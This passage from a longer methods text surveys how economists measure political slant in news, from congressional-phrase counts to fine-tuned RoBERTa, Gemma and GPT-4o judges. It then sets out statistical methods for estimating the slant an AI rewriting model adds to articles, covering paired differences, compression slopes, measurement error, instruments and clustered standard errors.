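In *Media Slant is Contagious*, Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2025) used the penalised model to study whether local newspapers moved right when Fox News, the conservative cable channel, gained viewers nearby. They trained the model on 182,943 congressional speeches from 2005 to 2008 and tracked 14,224 two-word phrases. They left out phrases that only one party used because these were likely to be peculiar to Congress.

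They then scored roughly the first 80 words of each of 15.1 million articles from 718 papers. An article's score is the average party effect, φ, of the tracked phrases in it. Articles with positive scores count as Republican and those with negative scores as Democratic. A newspaper's slant is the share of its articles that count as Republican.

Places that like Fox may also have conservative papers for other reasons, so the researchers used Fox's channel number on the local cable system to isolate the effect of Fox viewing. Channels with low numbers attract more viewers, and the numbers depend largely on historical accident. Where Fox viewing was one standard deviation higher because of the channel number, the local paper's slant was about half a standard deviation more Republican. Stories on purely local subjects shifted too, so the papers were not just copying Fox's national coverage.

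The evidence that the scores capture political slant is weaker. The model identified the party behind 64% of the speeches, but it had been trained on those speeches, and always guessing "Democrat" would have been right 55% of the time. It classed 71% of Republican speeches as Republican, but also 42% of Democratic ones. On television transcripts, which were not in its training data, it classed as Republican 48% of those from Fox and 34% of those from MSNBC, a liberal channel. Fox correctly ranks as more Republican than MSNBC, but the two channels overlap a lot.

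Human readers did not check the slant scores of the model trained on Congress. They read 2,108 newspaper snippets, but only to say whether each was local news. The test of slant with human readers comes from an earlier version of the paper, in which Widmer, Galletta and Ash (2022) trained a different model to tell Fox transcripts from CNN and MSNBC transcripts. American college students read 80-word snippets and guessed the source correctly 73% to 78% of the time, while the model was correct 73% of the time.

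The television model was good at identifying channels, which isn't quite the same as identifying their politics. The phrases that helped it most included presenters' names, such as Sean Hannity of Fox and Anderson Cooper of CNN. A transcript that mentions Hannity probably comes from Fox, whatever its argument.

The level of the newspaper scores also depends on which speeches the model was trained on. In the average newspaper, 21% of articles counted as Republican and 49% as Democratic in 2001–04, compared with 36% and 33% in 2005–08. Local newspapers probably did not change that much in four years. The researchers trained a separate model for each period, and the phrases that separated the parties had changed. A source text and its rewrite therefore need to be scored with the same model and the same coefficients.

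### One article is too little text

About 31% of the articles in the average paper scored exactly zero, mostly because 80 words often contain no tracked phrase. The phrases with the largest party effects are especially scarce. "Death tax" appeared 1,408 times in the newspaper snippets from 2005 to 2008, less than once per 10,000 snippets.

A single phrase can determine an article's whole score, as in the reporter's paragraph about the estate tax. Widmer and colleagues print ten strongly partisan snippets with their scores, and eight of the scores equal the party effect of a single phrase. An editorial in the *Roanoke Times* about doctors and guns scored −3.55, the value for "gun safety". An item in the *Chattanooga Times Free Press* about Israel's security wall scored 2.50, the value for "harm come", because it mentioned the supposed harm that "comes to" someone.

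If a model changed those words to "damage done to", the item would lose its Republican score, even though its argument about the wall would stay the same.

Pooling many pairs lets accidental moves like this cancel out, but even a whole newspaper can have too few articles for this. Most newspapers' slant was within a few points of 36%, but the lowest was 0% and the highest was 100%. Widmer and colleagues checked that their results held without the newspapers that had fewer than 1,000 articles.

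Pooling works only if the researcher keeps the direction of each change. Suppose a model's edits move each article's score by 0.1, to the left or right at random. Over thousands of pairs, the average change is close to zero, but the average size of the change, ignoring direction, is 0.1 however many pairs there are. A study that reported this 0.1 as the slant the model adds would make the same kind of error as the plug-in estimate, because sizes can't be negative and so can't cancel.

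### Sources and rewrites as two parties

The partisanship formula works for any two groups, so a researcher could replace the Republicans with the source texts and the Democrats with the rewrites. The result would measure how easily an observer could tell a rewrite from a source text after seeing one phrase, but not whether the rewrites lean politically or in which direction.

If a model changes "a lot of" to "numerous" and "find out" to "determine" wherever they occur, partisanship in this sense would be well above 0.5 even for articles about gardening. The leave-out and penalised estimators would not remove the difference, because they correct for chance differences and these changes are systematic. Shuffling the labels would only confirm that the two sets of texts differ.

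The formula measures political slant only if the two groups it compares are political. The researcher can estimate the party effects from language used in Congress, fix them, and apply them to both versions of each article, as Widmer and colleagues did with newspapers. Fixed coefficients do not remove every stylistic effect, as "harm come" shows, but changing "a lot of" to "numerous" will usually not affect the score.

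One can also compare conservative writers with liberal ones, first in their source texts and then in the rewrites. If π falls towards 0.5, the model has made the two sides harder to tell apart. But small-sample bias affects this comparison too, because summaries are much shorter than their sources. Suppose the two groups' language does not differ at all. Their articles contain 40,000 uses of 1,000 different phrases, split evenly between the groups, and the summaries contain 5,000 uses of 800 phrases. The plug-in estimate would average 0.51 for the articles and 0.58 for the summaries, so summarising would seem to have made the two sides easier to tell apart.

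The leave-out estimator largely avoids this, provided that the researcher leaves out every text by the same writer. If a columnist wrote five of the articles and the researcher left out only one, the other four would still contain that columnist's favourite phrases, and the observer would recognise the columnist's habits rather than the party's language.

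## Why did economists move from phrase counts to trained language models?

A phrase measure counts "death tax" the same whether a senator uses the term in earnest or a columnist mocks it. It is also unreliable for single articles, and answering some questions requires a score for each article, such as whether a reporter's slant changes after moving to a new employer. To answer such questions, economists have turned to language models, which use the surrounding words and can score any text.

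A model still needs a source for what counts as "Republican" or "Democratic." Some researchers use the articles politicians share, others use expert ratings, and others ask a general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Learning from the articles politicians share

Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, kept politicians as the standard but used the news they shared instead of their speeches. They collected articles that American politicians had linked to on Twitter and labelled each one with the poster's party. They removed the 3% of posts that criticised the article, which left 182,538 labelled items, 128,105 from Democrats and 54,433 from Republicans. They used about 70% of these for training, weighted so that the two parties counted equally in each month.

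The researchers started from RoBERTa, a language model that had learned general patterns of English by filling in missing words. It represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words before and after it, so "death tax" has a different representation in "repeal the death tax" than in "keep the death tax". They then fine-tuned the model, which means continuing its training on a narrower task. The task was to estimate p, the probability that the politician who shared an article was a Republican. The penalty for each estimate is

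−ln(p) if the politician was a Republican, and −ln(1 − p) if a Democrat.

If a Republican shared the article, the penalty is 0.11 for an estimate of 0.9 and 2.30 for an estimate of 0.1. Training adjusts the model's internal values to lower the total penalty. After training, p serves as the slant score of any article, from 0 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican).

RoBERTa can take in only 512 tokens, so the score of a longer article covers just its opening. This could distort a comparison with a rewrite. If a chatbot cuts a 1,000-token article to 500 tokens, comparing their scores means comparing about the first half of the article with the whole rewrite.

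On articles outside the training set, the model had a balanced accuracy of 82%. This is the average of its accuracy on articles Republicans shared and on those Democrats shared, so guessing would give 50%. Some of this accuracy might come from recognising outlets rather than slant. Republicans often share Breitbart, for example, so a model could predict the party from Breitbart's house style. Boxell and colleagues therefore trained further versions without any articles from the outlets in the test. These averaged 76.9%, compared with 83.1% when the training and test articles could come from the same outlets. With only five random splits of each kind, the difference could be due to chance, but even if it is real, most of the accuracy carries over to new outlets.

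The researchers also ranked words by how much they contributed to the scores. Among the top words, "climate" and "Detroit" pushed articles towards the Democrats, while "Texas", "percent" and "said" pushed them towards the Republicans. The ranking adds up a word's effect over many articles, so "said" may rank high mainly because it is common. But a chatbot that changed every "said" to "explained" might move an article's score a little without changing its politics. When the researchers replaced American place names with generic terms before training, accuracy fell to 79%. When they also replaced dates and the names of people and organisations, it fell to 75%.

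### Do the scores match what readers see?

A model can predict well who shares an article without measuring how slanted the article seems to readers. To check this, Boxell and colleagues used ratings that Budak, Goel and Rao collected for *Fair and Balanced?* (2016). Online workers read more than 10,000 political articles that 15 American outlets published in 2013. They rated how favourable each article was to the Republicans and, separately, to the Democrats, and the difference between the two ratings is the article's perceived slant. Two workers rated each article, and the comparison uses only the ratings of the one who could not see the outlet's name.

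Boxell and colleagues scored 5,673 of these articles in three ways, using RoBERTa, fastText (a simpler model that largely ignores word order), and a phrase classifier based on the 2019 model of congressional speech. All three were trained on articles that politicians shared.

| Score | Correlation with readers' ratings | Weight when all three predict the ratings together |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.29 | 0.26 |
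| fastText | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Phrase classifier | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The phrase classifier adds no predictive power once RoBERTa's score is included. Both were trained on the same news articles, so the quirks of congressional speech cannot explain the phrase classifier's poor performance. RoBERTa's advantage seems to come from using context.

A correlation of 0.29 is still low, partly because the ratings are noisy. Two workers' ratings of the same article had a correlation of only 0.39. If their errors were independent and equally large, even a perfect measure of slant would have a correlation of only √0.39, or 0.62, with one worker's rating. RoBERTa's correlation is a little under half that limit. RoBERTa is clearly better than counting phrases, but its score for a single article only weakly predicts how a particular reader would rate it.

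RoBERTa's outlet averages look more plausible than those based on think tank citations, which ranked the news pages of the *Wall Street Journal* as the most liberal. RoBERTa gives those pages an average of 0.44, to the right of the *New York Times* (0.26) and slightly to the left of the average for all newspapers (0.47).

### Following journalists to a new newspaper

Boxell and colleagues needed scores for single articles because they wanted to separate the influence of journalists from that of the papers they work for. Liberal journalists may choose liberal papers, so a difference in slant between papers could come from either. Comparing the same journalist's work at two papers separates the two influences, at least in part. The researchers scored about 9 million bylined news articles published in 279 American newspapers between 2013 and 2018, and looked for journalists who had changed papers.

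Across 5,429 moves between newspapers, journalists' slant shifted by 77% of the gap between the two papers' average slants (95% confidence interval, 64% to 90%), with each journalist's own articles left out of both averages. For a reporter who moved from a paper with an average slant of 0.30 to one with an average of 0.50, that would be a rise of about 0.15. The rise would be the full 0.20 if reporters wrote what each paper wanted, and zero if they wrote the same way everywhere. The shift appeared in the first article at the new paper and hardly changed over the next four.

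The reporters might simply have moved to topics that score differently. To test this, Boxell and colleagues replaced each article's score with its topic's average and repeated the analysis. The shift almost disappeared, so the reporters had mostly changed how they covered a topic or which stories they picked within it.

The other 23% suggests that journalists take something of their own with them, but it could be their sources, expertise or writing style rather than their politics. And if a paper hires someone for a job that calls for a different slant from its average, the estimate will fall below 100% even if journalists have no preferences. In the researchers' fuller model, which is meant to adjust for who moves where, journalists explain about 10% of the variation in article slant.

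They found no sign that owners matter more. In 31 changes of ownership, the acquired papers did not move towards the average slant of the new owner's other papers. This is consistent with Gentzkow and Shapiro's result on owners.

### Learning from expert ratings

Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, used human ratings as their standard for slant. They hired two raters with graduate degrees in political science and criminal justice, who read 3,759 American news articles from 2019 without seeing the sources. The raters scored each article on a seven-point scale, later centred to run from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing). The researchers told them to consider partisan vocabulary, which is mainly what phrase counts capture, as well as the position the article took and whether it stressed issues that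 matter to one party's base.

The raters disagreed about the direction of slant in 6% of articles. A research assistant then rated those articles and replaced the rating he disagreed with.

Braghieri and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on 3,033 of the articles and tested it on another 726. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average expert rating. Fine-tuning raised the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the articles, from 0.50 to 0.71.

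The experts' ratings contain errors too, which limits how well any model can match them. After the assistant's corrections, the correlation between the two experts was 0.72. If their errors are independent, a perfect measure would have a correlation of

√[2 × 0.72 / (1 + 0.72)] ≈ 0.91

with the average of their ratings, and the model reaches 84% of that. The true limit may be lower, because the experts' original ratings had a correlation of only 0.56 and the corrections were not independent of them.

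The two studies used different human ratings, so these figures do not show that Gemma is a much better measure than RoBERTa. Gemma was also tested on ratings by the same two experts whose judgments it was trained on, and both described themselves as weakly liberal. A better test compared Gemma's scores with ratings of 512 articles by Ad Fontes Media, a media watchdog whose panels include one rater each from the left, centre and right. The correlation was 0.83.

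The researchers then scored just over a million articles on politics and public affairs from about 100 popular American news sites. The average Fox News article was 0.88 points to the right of the average *New York Times* article, but at least half of each outlet's articles were neutral or leaned the other way. Using the expert ratings directly, and correcting for disagreement between raters, they estimated that 70% of the variation in slant was within outlets. Much of that variation reflects the type of article. About 43% of opinion pieces scored at least 2 points from the centre, compared with 2% of other articles.

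On Facebook, the average article that Republicans clicked on was 0.78 points to the right of the average article that Democrats clicked on. The researchers repeated the calculation after giving every article the average score of its outlet, as many earlier studies had done. The gap measured from individual articles was 53% larger than the gap measured from outlet averages.

Outlet averages could hide the effect of a rewriting model in the same way. If a model moved a newspaper's left-leaning articles half a point to the right and an equal number of right-leaning ones half a point to the left, the newspaper's average would stay the same even though the model had changed all of those articles.

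Braghieri and colleagues also give an example of slant that does not depend on a partisan phrase. Three articles reported Donald Trump's remarks on the border wall at Easter. The article that scored −1 called the administration's efforts botched, the one that scored 0 quoted Trump without comment, and the one that scored 1 discussed the administration's accomplishments.

### Asking a general model

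A language model used as a judge needs only a prompt, not training examples. In *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score news articles from −5 to 5 for how closely they aligned with Democratic or Republican views, and explain each score. Three doctoral students checked the results for 50 articles. They fully agreed with about 73% of the explanations of political lean and somewhat agreed with another 13%. But they saw the model's answers before giving their own, which Haider and colleagues acknowledge may have swayed them.

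Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*. They split American television transcripts into segments of about 800 words and had GPT-4o score each one from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Three trained research assistants independently rated 250 of the segments. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the assistants' average rating, and the model agreed with individual assistants about as well as they agreed with one another.

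The 0.92 correlation probably overstates how well the judge works on ordinary news. The researchers chose segments from across the range of scores, so the sample contains a far larger share of extreme segments than a typical day of television. A wide spread of scores makes a high correlation easier to reach.

For comparison, they built a phrase measure from congressional speeches. They used an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of less useful phrases, to predict how conservatively members of Congress vote, based on their use of 1,000 partisan phrases. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the voting of members outside the training set, but on the television segments the measure's correlation with the human ratings was only 0.225.

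An 800-word segment is a hard test for a method designed to score a year of a newspaper's output. Congressional speech also seems to be a poor benchmark for television. Dutta and colleagues tried a version of the 2019 partisanship measure that compared the wording of cable news segments with that of broadcast news instead of with congressional speech. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.82 on 224 segments. Word counts can therefore do well on text this short when the comparison text is similar and many of the segments are strongly partisan. The newspaper articles in the Budak ratings were probably harder to score.

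Scoring all 3.5 million segments with GPT-4o would have cost too much. The researchers had it score about 86,000, used half of those to train a small neural network to imitate it, and tested the network on the rest. The network's scores explained 80% of the variation in GPT-4o's.

### Eight features behind a score

To find out what the scores reflected, Dutta and colleagues read GPT-4o's explanations and listed eight recurring features. GPT-4o then marked each feature as present or absent in each segment. A linear regression on these eight yes-or-no answers explained 73% of the variation in the scores. A segment with none of the features has a predicted score of 50.4, and each feature changes it as follows.

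| Feature | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Reinforces Republican views | +17.1 |
| Criticises Democratic views | +8.6 |
| Blames Democrats | +6.8 |
| Reinforces Democratic views | −10.4 |
| Blames Republicans | −9.1 |
| Criticises Republican views | −8.2 |
| Uses inflammatory language | +1.2 |
| Focuses on facts | 0.0 |

Suppose GPT-4o marked the reporter's paragraph about the estate tax as reinforcing Republican views and found none of the other features that affect the score. The paragraph's predicted score would be 67.5. If GPT-4o did not mark the rewrite as reinforcing those views, the predicted score would fall to 50.4, and the table would attribute the 17-point drop to that feature. But yes-or-no features can miss an edit that weakens an argument without removing it. The rewrite still contains half of Ruth Keller's complaint, and if GPT-4o marked the feature as present because of that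 half, the predicted score would not change.

GPT-4o supplied both the features and the scores, so the 73% could also partly reflect its consistency with itself. Dutta and colleagues therefore reran the regression with the help of the human ratings. All six features that involve a party kept their direction and remained statistically significant.

The features also show differences between channels that a single score cannot. Fox News reinforced Republican views in 70% of its segments and criticised Democratic views in 62%. MSNBC criticised more than it reinforced, with criticism of Republican views in 53% of segments and reinforcement of Democratic ones in 39%. A model that cut the criticism from a transcript but left the praise could therefore affect the two channels differently.

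### Giving up the list of phrases

The old phrase lists made mistakes easy to find because anyone could trace an odd score to a phrase such as "harm come". A fine-tuned model spreads the same decision over millions of internal values, none of which is simply the weight of a phrase. Boxell and colleagues' word rankings recover some of the lost information, but they describe average effects and may not explain a particular score. GPT-4o's written explanations are easier to follow, but a sensible explanation may not describe how the model produced the score.

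The units have also lost some of their meaning. Gentzkow and Shapiro's scores could be read as shares of the Bush vote. Boxell and colleagues' scores are still tied to politicians, but through what they share rather than what they say. A score of 1 from Braghieri and colleagues' model predicts what their experts would have said about an article in 2019. A score of 60 from GPT-4o is defined only by GPT-4o and its prompt.

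Slant scores depend on which model assigns them. When Dutta and colleagues gave the same prompt to four other models, the main differences between channels remained, but the models scored on different scales. Compared with GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast gave more extreme scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave scores closer to the centre. The same edit could therefore seem to add more slant when Grok scores it than when Gemini does.

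Haider and colleagues score political lean rather than bias because, they argue, many contested issues have no objective standard of bias. Lean scores still depend on the judge's associations. GPT-4o tended to score articles that supported social justice movements as leaning Democratic, even if they neither endorsed nor criticised a party. As with phrase scores, subtracting the original's score from the rewrite's should remove much of this effect if the topic stays the same and the same judge scores both texts. Braghieri and colleagues have released their model's weights, so other researchers can keep using the same version. Researchers who use GPT-4o depend on OpenAI to keep it available.

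## How is a slant score turned into an estimate of what the model added?

A single rewrite that scores 0.15 to the left of its source is weak evidence about the model. The scorer may have misjudged either text, and the model might edit the article differently a second time. Researchers therefore score many pairs of sources and rewrites and average the differences.

Suppose that a scale runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and that a newsroom has a set of articles and a model's rewrite of each. The simplest estimate is

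mean added slant = (1/n) Σ [S(rewrite) − S(source text)]

where n is the number of pairs. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in this mean, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n. The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval.

Subtracting within pairs is much more precise than comparing a pile of rewrites with a pile of unrelated articles. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this point about two models that answer the same test questions, and the algebra is the same for rewrites:

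variance of the differences = variance of source scores + variance of rewrite scores − 2 × covariance

Rewrites of conservative articles mostly stay conservative, so the covariance between source and rewrite scores is large. Suppose the variance is 0.20 for the source scores and 0.124 for the rewrite scores, and the covariance is 0.112. The variance of the differences is then 0.10. If the rewrites came from other articles, the covariance would be zero and the variance of the differences would be 0.324, so the researcher would need more than three times as many texts for the same precision.

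### The average depends on the source texts

A precise average can still mislead, because a model may move conservative and liberal articles in opposite directions. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this with a straight line:

rewrite score = m × source score + (1 − m) × ν

The neutral point, ν, is the score that the model leaves unchanged. The slope, m, measures how much the model compresses the differences between texts' scores. If m is 1, the differences stay the same size, and if m is 0, every rewrite scores ν. If m is between 0 and 1, each rewrite's score is a weighted average of the original text's score and ν.

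Subtracting the source score from both sides and averaging over the texts gives

mean added slant = (1 − m) × (ν − average source score)

Take a model with a slope of 0.7 and a neutral point of −0.1, slightly left of centre.

| Average source score | Average rewrite score | Mean added slant |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| −0.4 | −0.31 | +0.09 |

A researcher at a conservative newspaper would conclude that the model leans left and one at a liberal newspaper that it leans right, even though both measured correctly. A third researcher, with a balanced set of articles, would find almost no shift.

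A study therefore has to report the slope and the neutral point, with confidence intervals, as well as the mean difference and the average and spread of its source scores. An editor can then put another newspaper's average into the formula. The predicted shift for a balanced set of sources, here −0.03, is the most useful figure for describing the model's overall direction.

Estimating the line requires source texts from both the left and the right. If all the articles score close to +0.4, a slope of 0.7 with a neutral point of −0.1 can't be distinguished from a uniform shift of 0.15 to the left. A uniform shift has a slope of 1 and no neutral point, because it moves every text. When the slope is close to 1 but not equal to it, the neutral point exists but is very hard to estimate. With an intercept of −0.03, a slope of 0.97 puts the neutral point at −1, the far left of the scale, and a slope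 of 0.99 puts it at −3, which is off the scale. The predicted shift at the centre is −0.03 in both cases, which is another reason to report that shift.

The line is also an approximation. Tsirtsis and colleagues used it for their mathematical results, but when they simulated social networks they used curves fitted to actual edits. A model might reduce the slant of extreme articles and increase the slant of mild ones, and a single slope would average the two effects and describe neither. Plotting rewrite scores against source scores would show this.

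The estimate also depends on which pairs of posts and rewrites are kept. In their main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues left out rewrites that landed on the opposite side of the issue from the original post, because a user would be unlikely to publish them. This exclusion is reasonable for predicting what people will post, but it removes some of the largest changes. The overall conclusions were the same when those rewrites were included, and other studies should also test their results with and without them.

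### Rewriting a rewrite

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had already used a line of this kind to study what happens when models rewrite each other's output. They passed each of 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites and scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not for politics. They fitted a line that predicts the score at the end of the chain from the score at the start. One minus the slope measures how strongly the texts are pulled towards a common point, and the intercept divided by one minus the slope gives that point.

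Instructions to rephrase the text produced the weakest pull, instructions to take inspiration from it produced a stronger one, and instructions to continue it produced the strongest. If slant behaves the same way, a slope estimated from copy-edits will understate the compression in summaries or articles drafted from notes.

Repeated rewriting also compounds the change in slant. In the example above, an article at +0.4 would score 0.25 after one pass, 0.145 after two and about 0.07 after three, if every pass followed the same line. A newsroom that uses one tool to edit an article and another to summarise it should measure the whole process, because either step alone could look harmless.

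### Errors in the source score look like compression

Suppose that an article's true slant is +0.4, but it scores +0.6 because it quotes a Republican senator at length. The model rewords the quotation without changing the article's slant, and the rewrite scores +0.4. The article seems to have moved 0.2 towards the centre. Errors in the other direction are just as common, so the mean difference is still right on average. But the errors bias the slope, because articles with unusually high source scores tend to have errors that pushed their scores up, and the rewrites don't repeat those errors.

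Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, give the standard formula. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to everything else that affects the rewrite's score, the slope shrinks in proportion to the reliability of the source score:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

In the example, the source scores had a variance of 0.20. If 0.16 comes from real differences in slant and 0.04 from error, the reliability is 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8, and the estimated slope falls from 0.7 to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The researcher would report that the model removes 44% of the differences in slant between articles, when it actually removes 30%.

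A less reliable score shrinks the estimated slope much more. In the reader ratings that Boxell and colleagues used, two workers' ratings had a correlation of 0.39, which is also the reliability of one worker's rating if the workers' errors were independent and equally large. A study that used one such rating per source text would estimate a slope of 0.27 when the true slope was 0.7.

Errors in the rewrite's score make the slope less precise but do not bias it, as long as they are independent of errors in the source score. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) explains that the size of the bias in the slope depends only on errors in the predictor, which here is the source score.

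The neutral point goes wrong along with the slope. A fitted line passes through the average source score and the average rewrite score, so making it flatter changes where it meets the line of no change. For the articles that average +0.4, the mean shift is −0.15, and a slope of 0.56 puts the neutral point at

0.4 − 0.15 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ +0.06

The true neutral point is −0.1, so the researcher would put the model's centre on the wrong side of zero.

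Selecting articles by their scores causes a related problem. Suppose a researcher takes a large collection that averages zero and picks out strongly conservative articles, whose scores average +0.5. If the scores have a reliability of 0.8, the articles' true average is about +0.4. If the model rewrote them without changing their slant, the rewrites' scores would have new errors and average about +0.4, so the model would appear to have moved the articles 0.1 to the left. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the articles with one score and measuring the change with another, independent score.

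Tsirtsis and colleagues made a mild selection of this kind when they sampled only posts that their classifiers had placed on the correct side, which favours posts whose errors happened to be in that side's direction. They did this for both sides of each issue, so the effect on the average shift should partly cancel, but the selection could make compression look stronger than it is.

### When both texts share an error

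The source's score and the rewrite's score often contain the same error. For example, a model may leave "African American" in an article, and the phrase index then counts it as a liberal phrase both times. If a model returned every article unchanged, each rewrite would have the same score as its source, error included, and the slope would be exactly 1 however poor the scorer was.

Let s be the share of the source score's error that carries over to the rewrite. With a reliability of 0.8, the fitted slope is

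0.8 × m + 0.2 × s

If m is 0.7, the fitted slope is 0.56 when no error carries over and 0.76 when all of it does. Shared errors therefore make compression look weaker, because they add differences between articles that the model seems to preserve. When 70% of the error carries over, the downward and upward biases cancel, and the slope equals m by coincidence.

This makes different kinds of rewriting hard to compare. A copy-edit keeps most of the original wording and probably most of the scorer's errors, while a summary keeps less of both. Summaries could therefore appear to compress slant more than copy-edits even if the true slopes were the same.

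### Correcting the slope with a second score

A second score of each source text can remove both problems, provided that its errors are unrelated to those in the first score and in the rewrite's score. The corrected slope is

Cov(rewrite score, second source score) / Cov(first source score, second source score)

In the example, the covariances are 0.112 and 0.16, so their ratio is 0.7. Only real slant links the second score to the other two, so the errors don't affect the ratio. The second score can be on a different scale, because a change of scale multiplies both covariances by the same number, but the source and rewrite scores must share a scale.

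Economists call the second score an instrument. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) describes dealing with noisy measurement as the second major use of instruments in this kind of economics, after estimating causal effects. It says the usual confidence intervals should work well when the noisy variable is reasonably reliable.

Finding a score with independent errors is difficult. Running GPT-4o twice on the same article would not produce one, because the model's political associations would affect both runs. Ratings by people who did not help train the scorer are a better choice, though people and models can misread the same article in the same way. The researcher needs these ratings only for the source texts. The ratings can be noisy, but noise widens the confidence interval.

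Jerzak and Jessee warn that this correction overshoots if the researcher first rescales the noisy predictor to have a standard deviation of 1, as political scientists often do with measures of ideology. The rescaling has already undone part of the shrinkage. Using survey data, they estimated how political knowledge predicts whether people see voting as a duty. The slope was 0.42 without correction, 1.14 with the instrument, and 0.62 with their own method, which accounts for the rescaling.

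Studies of rewriting can avoid this by dividing the source and rewrite scores by the same number, or by not rescaling them at all. Rescaling the two sets separately would give each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which would erase any shift in the mean and any narrowing of the scores.

### How many articles, and how many runs?

A model that edits the same article twice will usually produce two different rewrites. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this run-to-run noise from the noise that comes from testing on one set of questions rather than another. For n articles with K rewrites each,

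variance of the mean difference = (variance between articles + variance between runs / K) / n

Extra runs reduce only the noise between runs, while extra articles also reduce the noise between articles. Wang compared many pairs of models on the same test questions and found that run-to-run noise was usually the larger part, so averaging several answers to each question made the comparisons much more precise. This may not be true of slant, but a small pilot with several rewrites of each article would show which part is larger.

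Miller gives a formula for choosing n in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance between articles + variance between runs / K) / δ²

Suppose that the variance of 0.10 in the example consists of 0.06 between articles and 0.04 between rewrites of the same article. Detecting the shift of −0.03 in a balanced set then takes about 870 articles with one rewrite each, or about 590 with five rewrites each. Adding more rewrites per article cannot reduce the number of articles below about 520. The shift of −0.15 in conservative articles takes only about 35 articles with one rewrite each to detect. A small study of articles from one side can therefore find a large, statistically significant shift and still leave the model's overall direction unknown.

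Some researchers reduce run-to-run noise by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against this unless the low setting is the one of interest, because it changes the behaviour under study and can bias the average. A study of newsroom use should therefore run the model at the newsroom's settings.

### Fifteen rewrites of one article are not fifteen articles

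Tsirtsis and colleagues ran each of three prompts five times, so every post had 15 rewrites, apart from the few requests that a model refused. With 400 posts, that design gives 6,000 rewrites but only 400 source texts. If an odd joke in one post misleads the scorer, it may affect all 15 differences for that post.

With the variances above, treating the 6,000 differences as independent would give a standard error of about 0.004. The correct figure, ignoring differences between prompts, is about 0.0125, roughly three times as large. Miller found the same threefold gap in a real reading test that asked many questions about each passage.

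The simplest remedy is to average the differences for each source text and use the averages as the data. Tsirtsis and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model with a separate term for each post and each prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests models with several paraphrases of each question, repeatedly resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases. A study of rewriting could do the same with source texts, keeping all the rewrites of a text together. If several articles are by one reporter or about one Senate vote, it would be safer to keep those together too.

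Adding articles doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt. The three prompts asked the models to improve a post, make it more engaging, or write a more polished version. A request for an engaging post might well strengthen an opinion that polishing would leave unchanged. Suppose the average shift varies between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 0.03. Using three prompts then leaves a standard error of 0.03/√3, or about 0.017, even with a million articles. Three prompts are also too few to estimate that variation well.

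The choice of judge model creates the same kind of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared the usual standard errors with ones that also allow for the choice of prompt and judge. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller in applications to safety and political ideology. In the safety application, the choice among three judges accounted for 44% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%.

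Subtracting the source score removes a judge's constant lean, but not disagreements between judges about particular articles or differences in how widely they spread their scores. Repeating the analysis with several judges would show how much these affect the estimate.

### Separating the model from the newsroom

Suppose one newspaper uses model A on articles that average +0.4, and another uses model B on articles that average −0.4. Model A seems to add −0.15 and model B +0.09, but A and B could be the same model, because the slope and neutral point above give both values.

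Giving the same articles to both models removes this problem. For each article, the researcher subtracts one model's rewrite score from the other's, which cancels out the source score and its errors. If each article can go through only one model, for instance because an editor has to approve the result, the researcher can assign articles to the models at random. The two sets of articles will then be alike on average, and chance differences will shrink as the number of articles grows.

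Researchers can also randomly assign some texts to a human copy editor who gets the same instructions as the model. Any editor might cut an emotional quotation to save space, so this comparison would show how much of the shift in slant comes from editing in general rather than from the model. Researchers can test the scorer itself with control rewrites, whose effect on slant they know or expect beforehand.

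Another check is to compare a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a test on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If such comparisons are significant more often than expected by chance, something is wrong with the scoring or the statistics.

This kind of experiment estimates what the model does under the researcher's conditions. In a newsroom, the result also depends on the newspaper's prompts and on which changes its editors accept. Boxell and colleagues' study of journalists who changed newspapers suggests a way to separate these influences. The equivalent of a journalist changing newspapers would be a newspaper replacing model A with model B.

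Suppose that at other newspapers, on articles with a similar mix of slant, model A adds −0.15 on average and model B adds −0.05, a gap of 0.10. If the added slant at a newspaper that switches from A to B goes from −0.12 to −0.05, the change is 70% of the gap. A figure near 100% would suggest that the model determines the added slant, while a figure near zero would suggest that the newspaper's prompts and editors determine it.

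No published study appears to have tried this proposal. It would require newspapers to keep their drafts, because published articles alone don't show how much of their slant the model added. Newspapers also choose when to switch models. A newspaper might drop a model because its editors dislike the model's slant, and rewrite its prompts in the same week. Boxell and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with journalists who changed jobs. Their estimate of how much journalists contribute to the differences between papers allows for such selection only if it is equally strong, on average, at the old paper and the new one.

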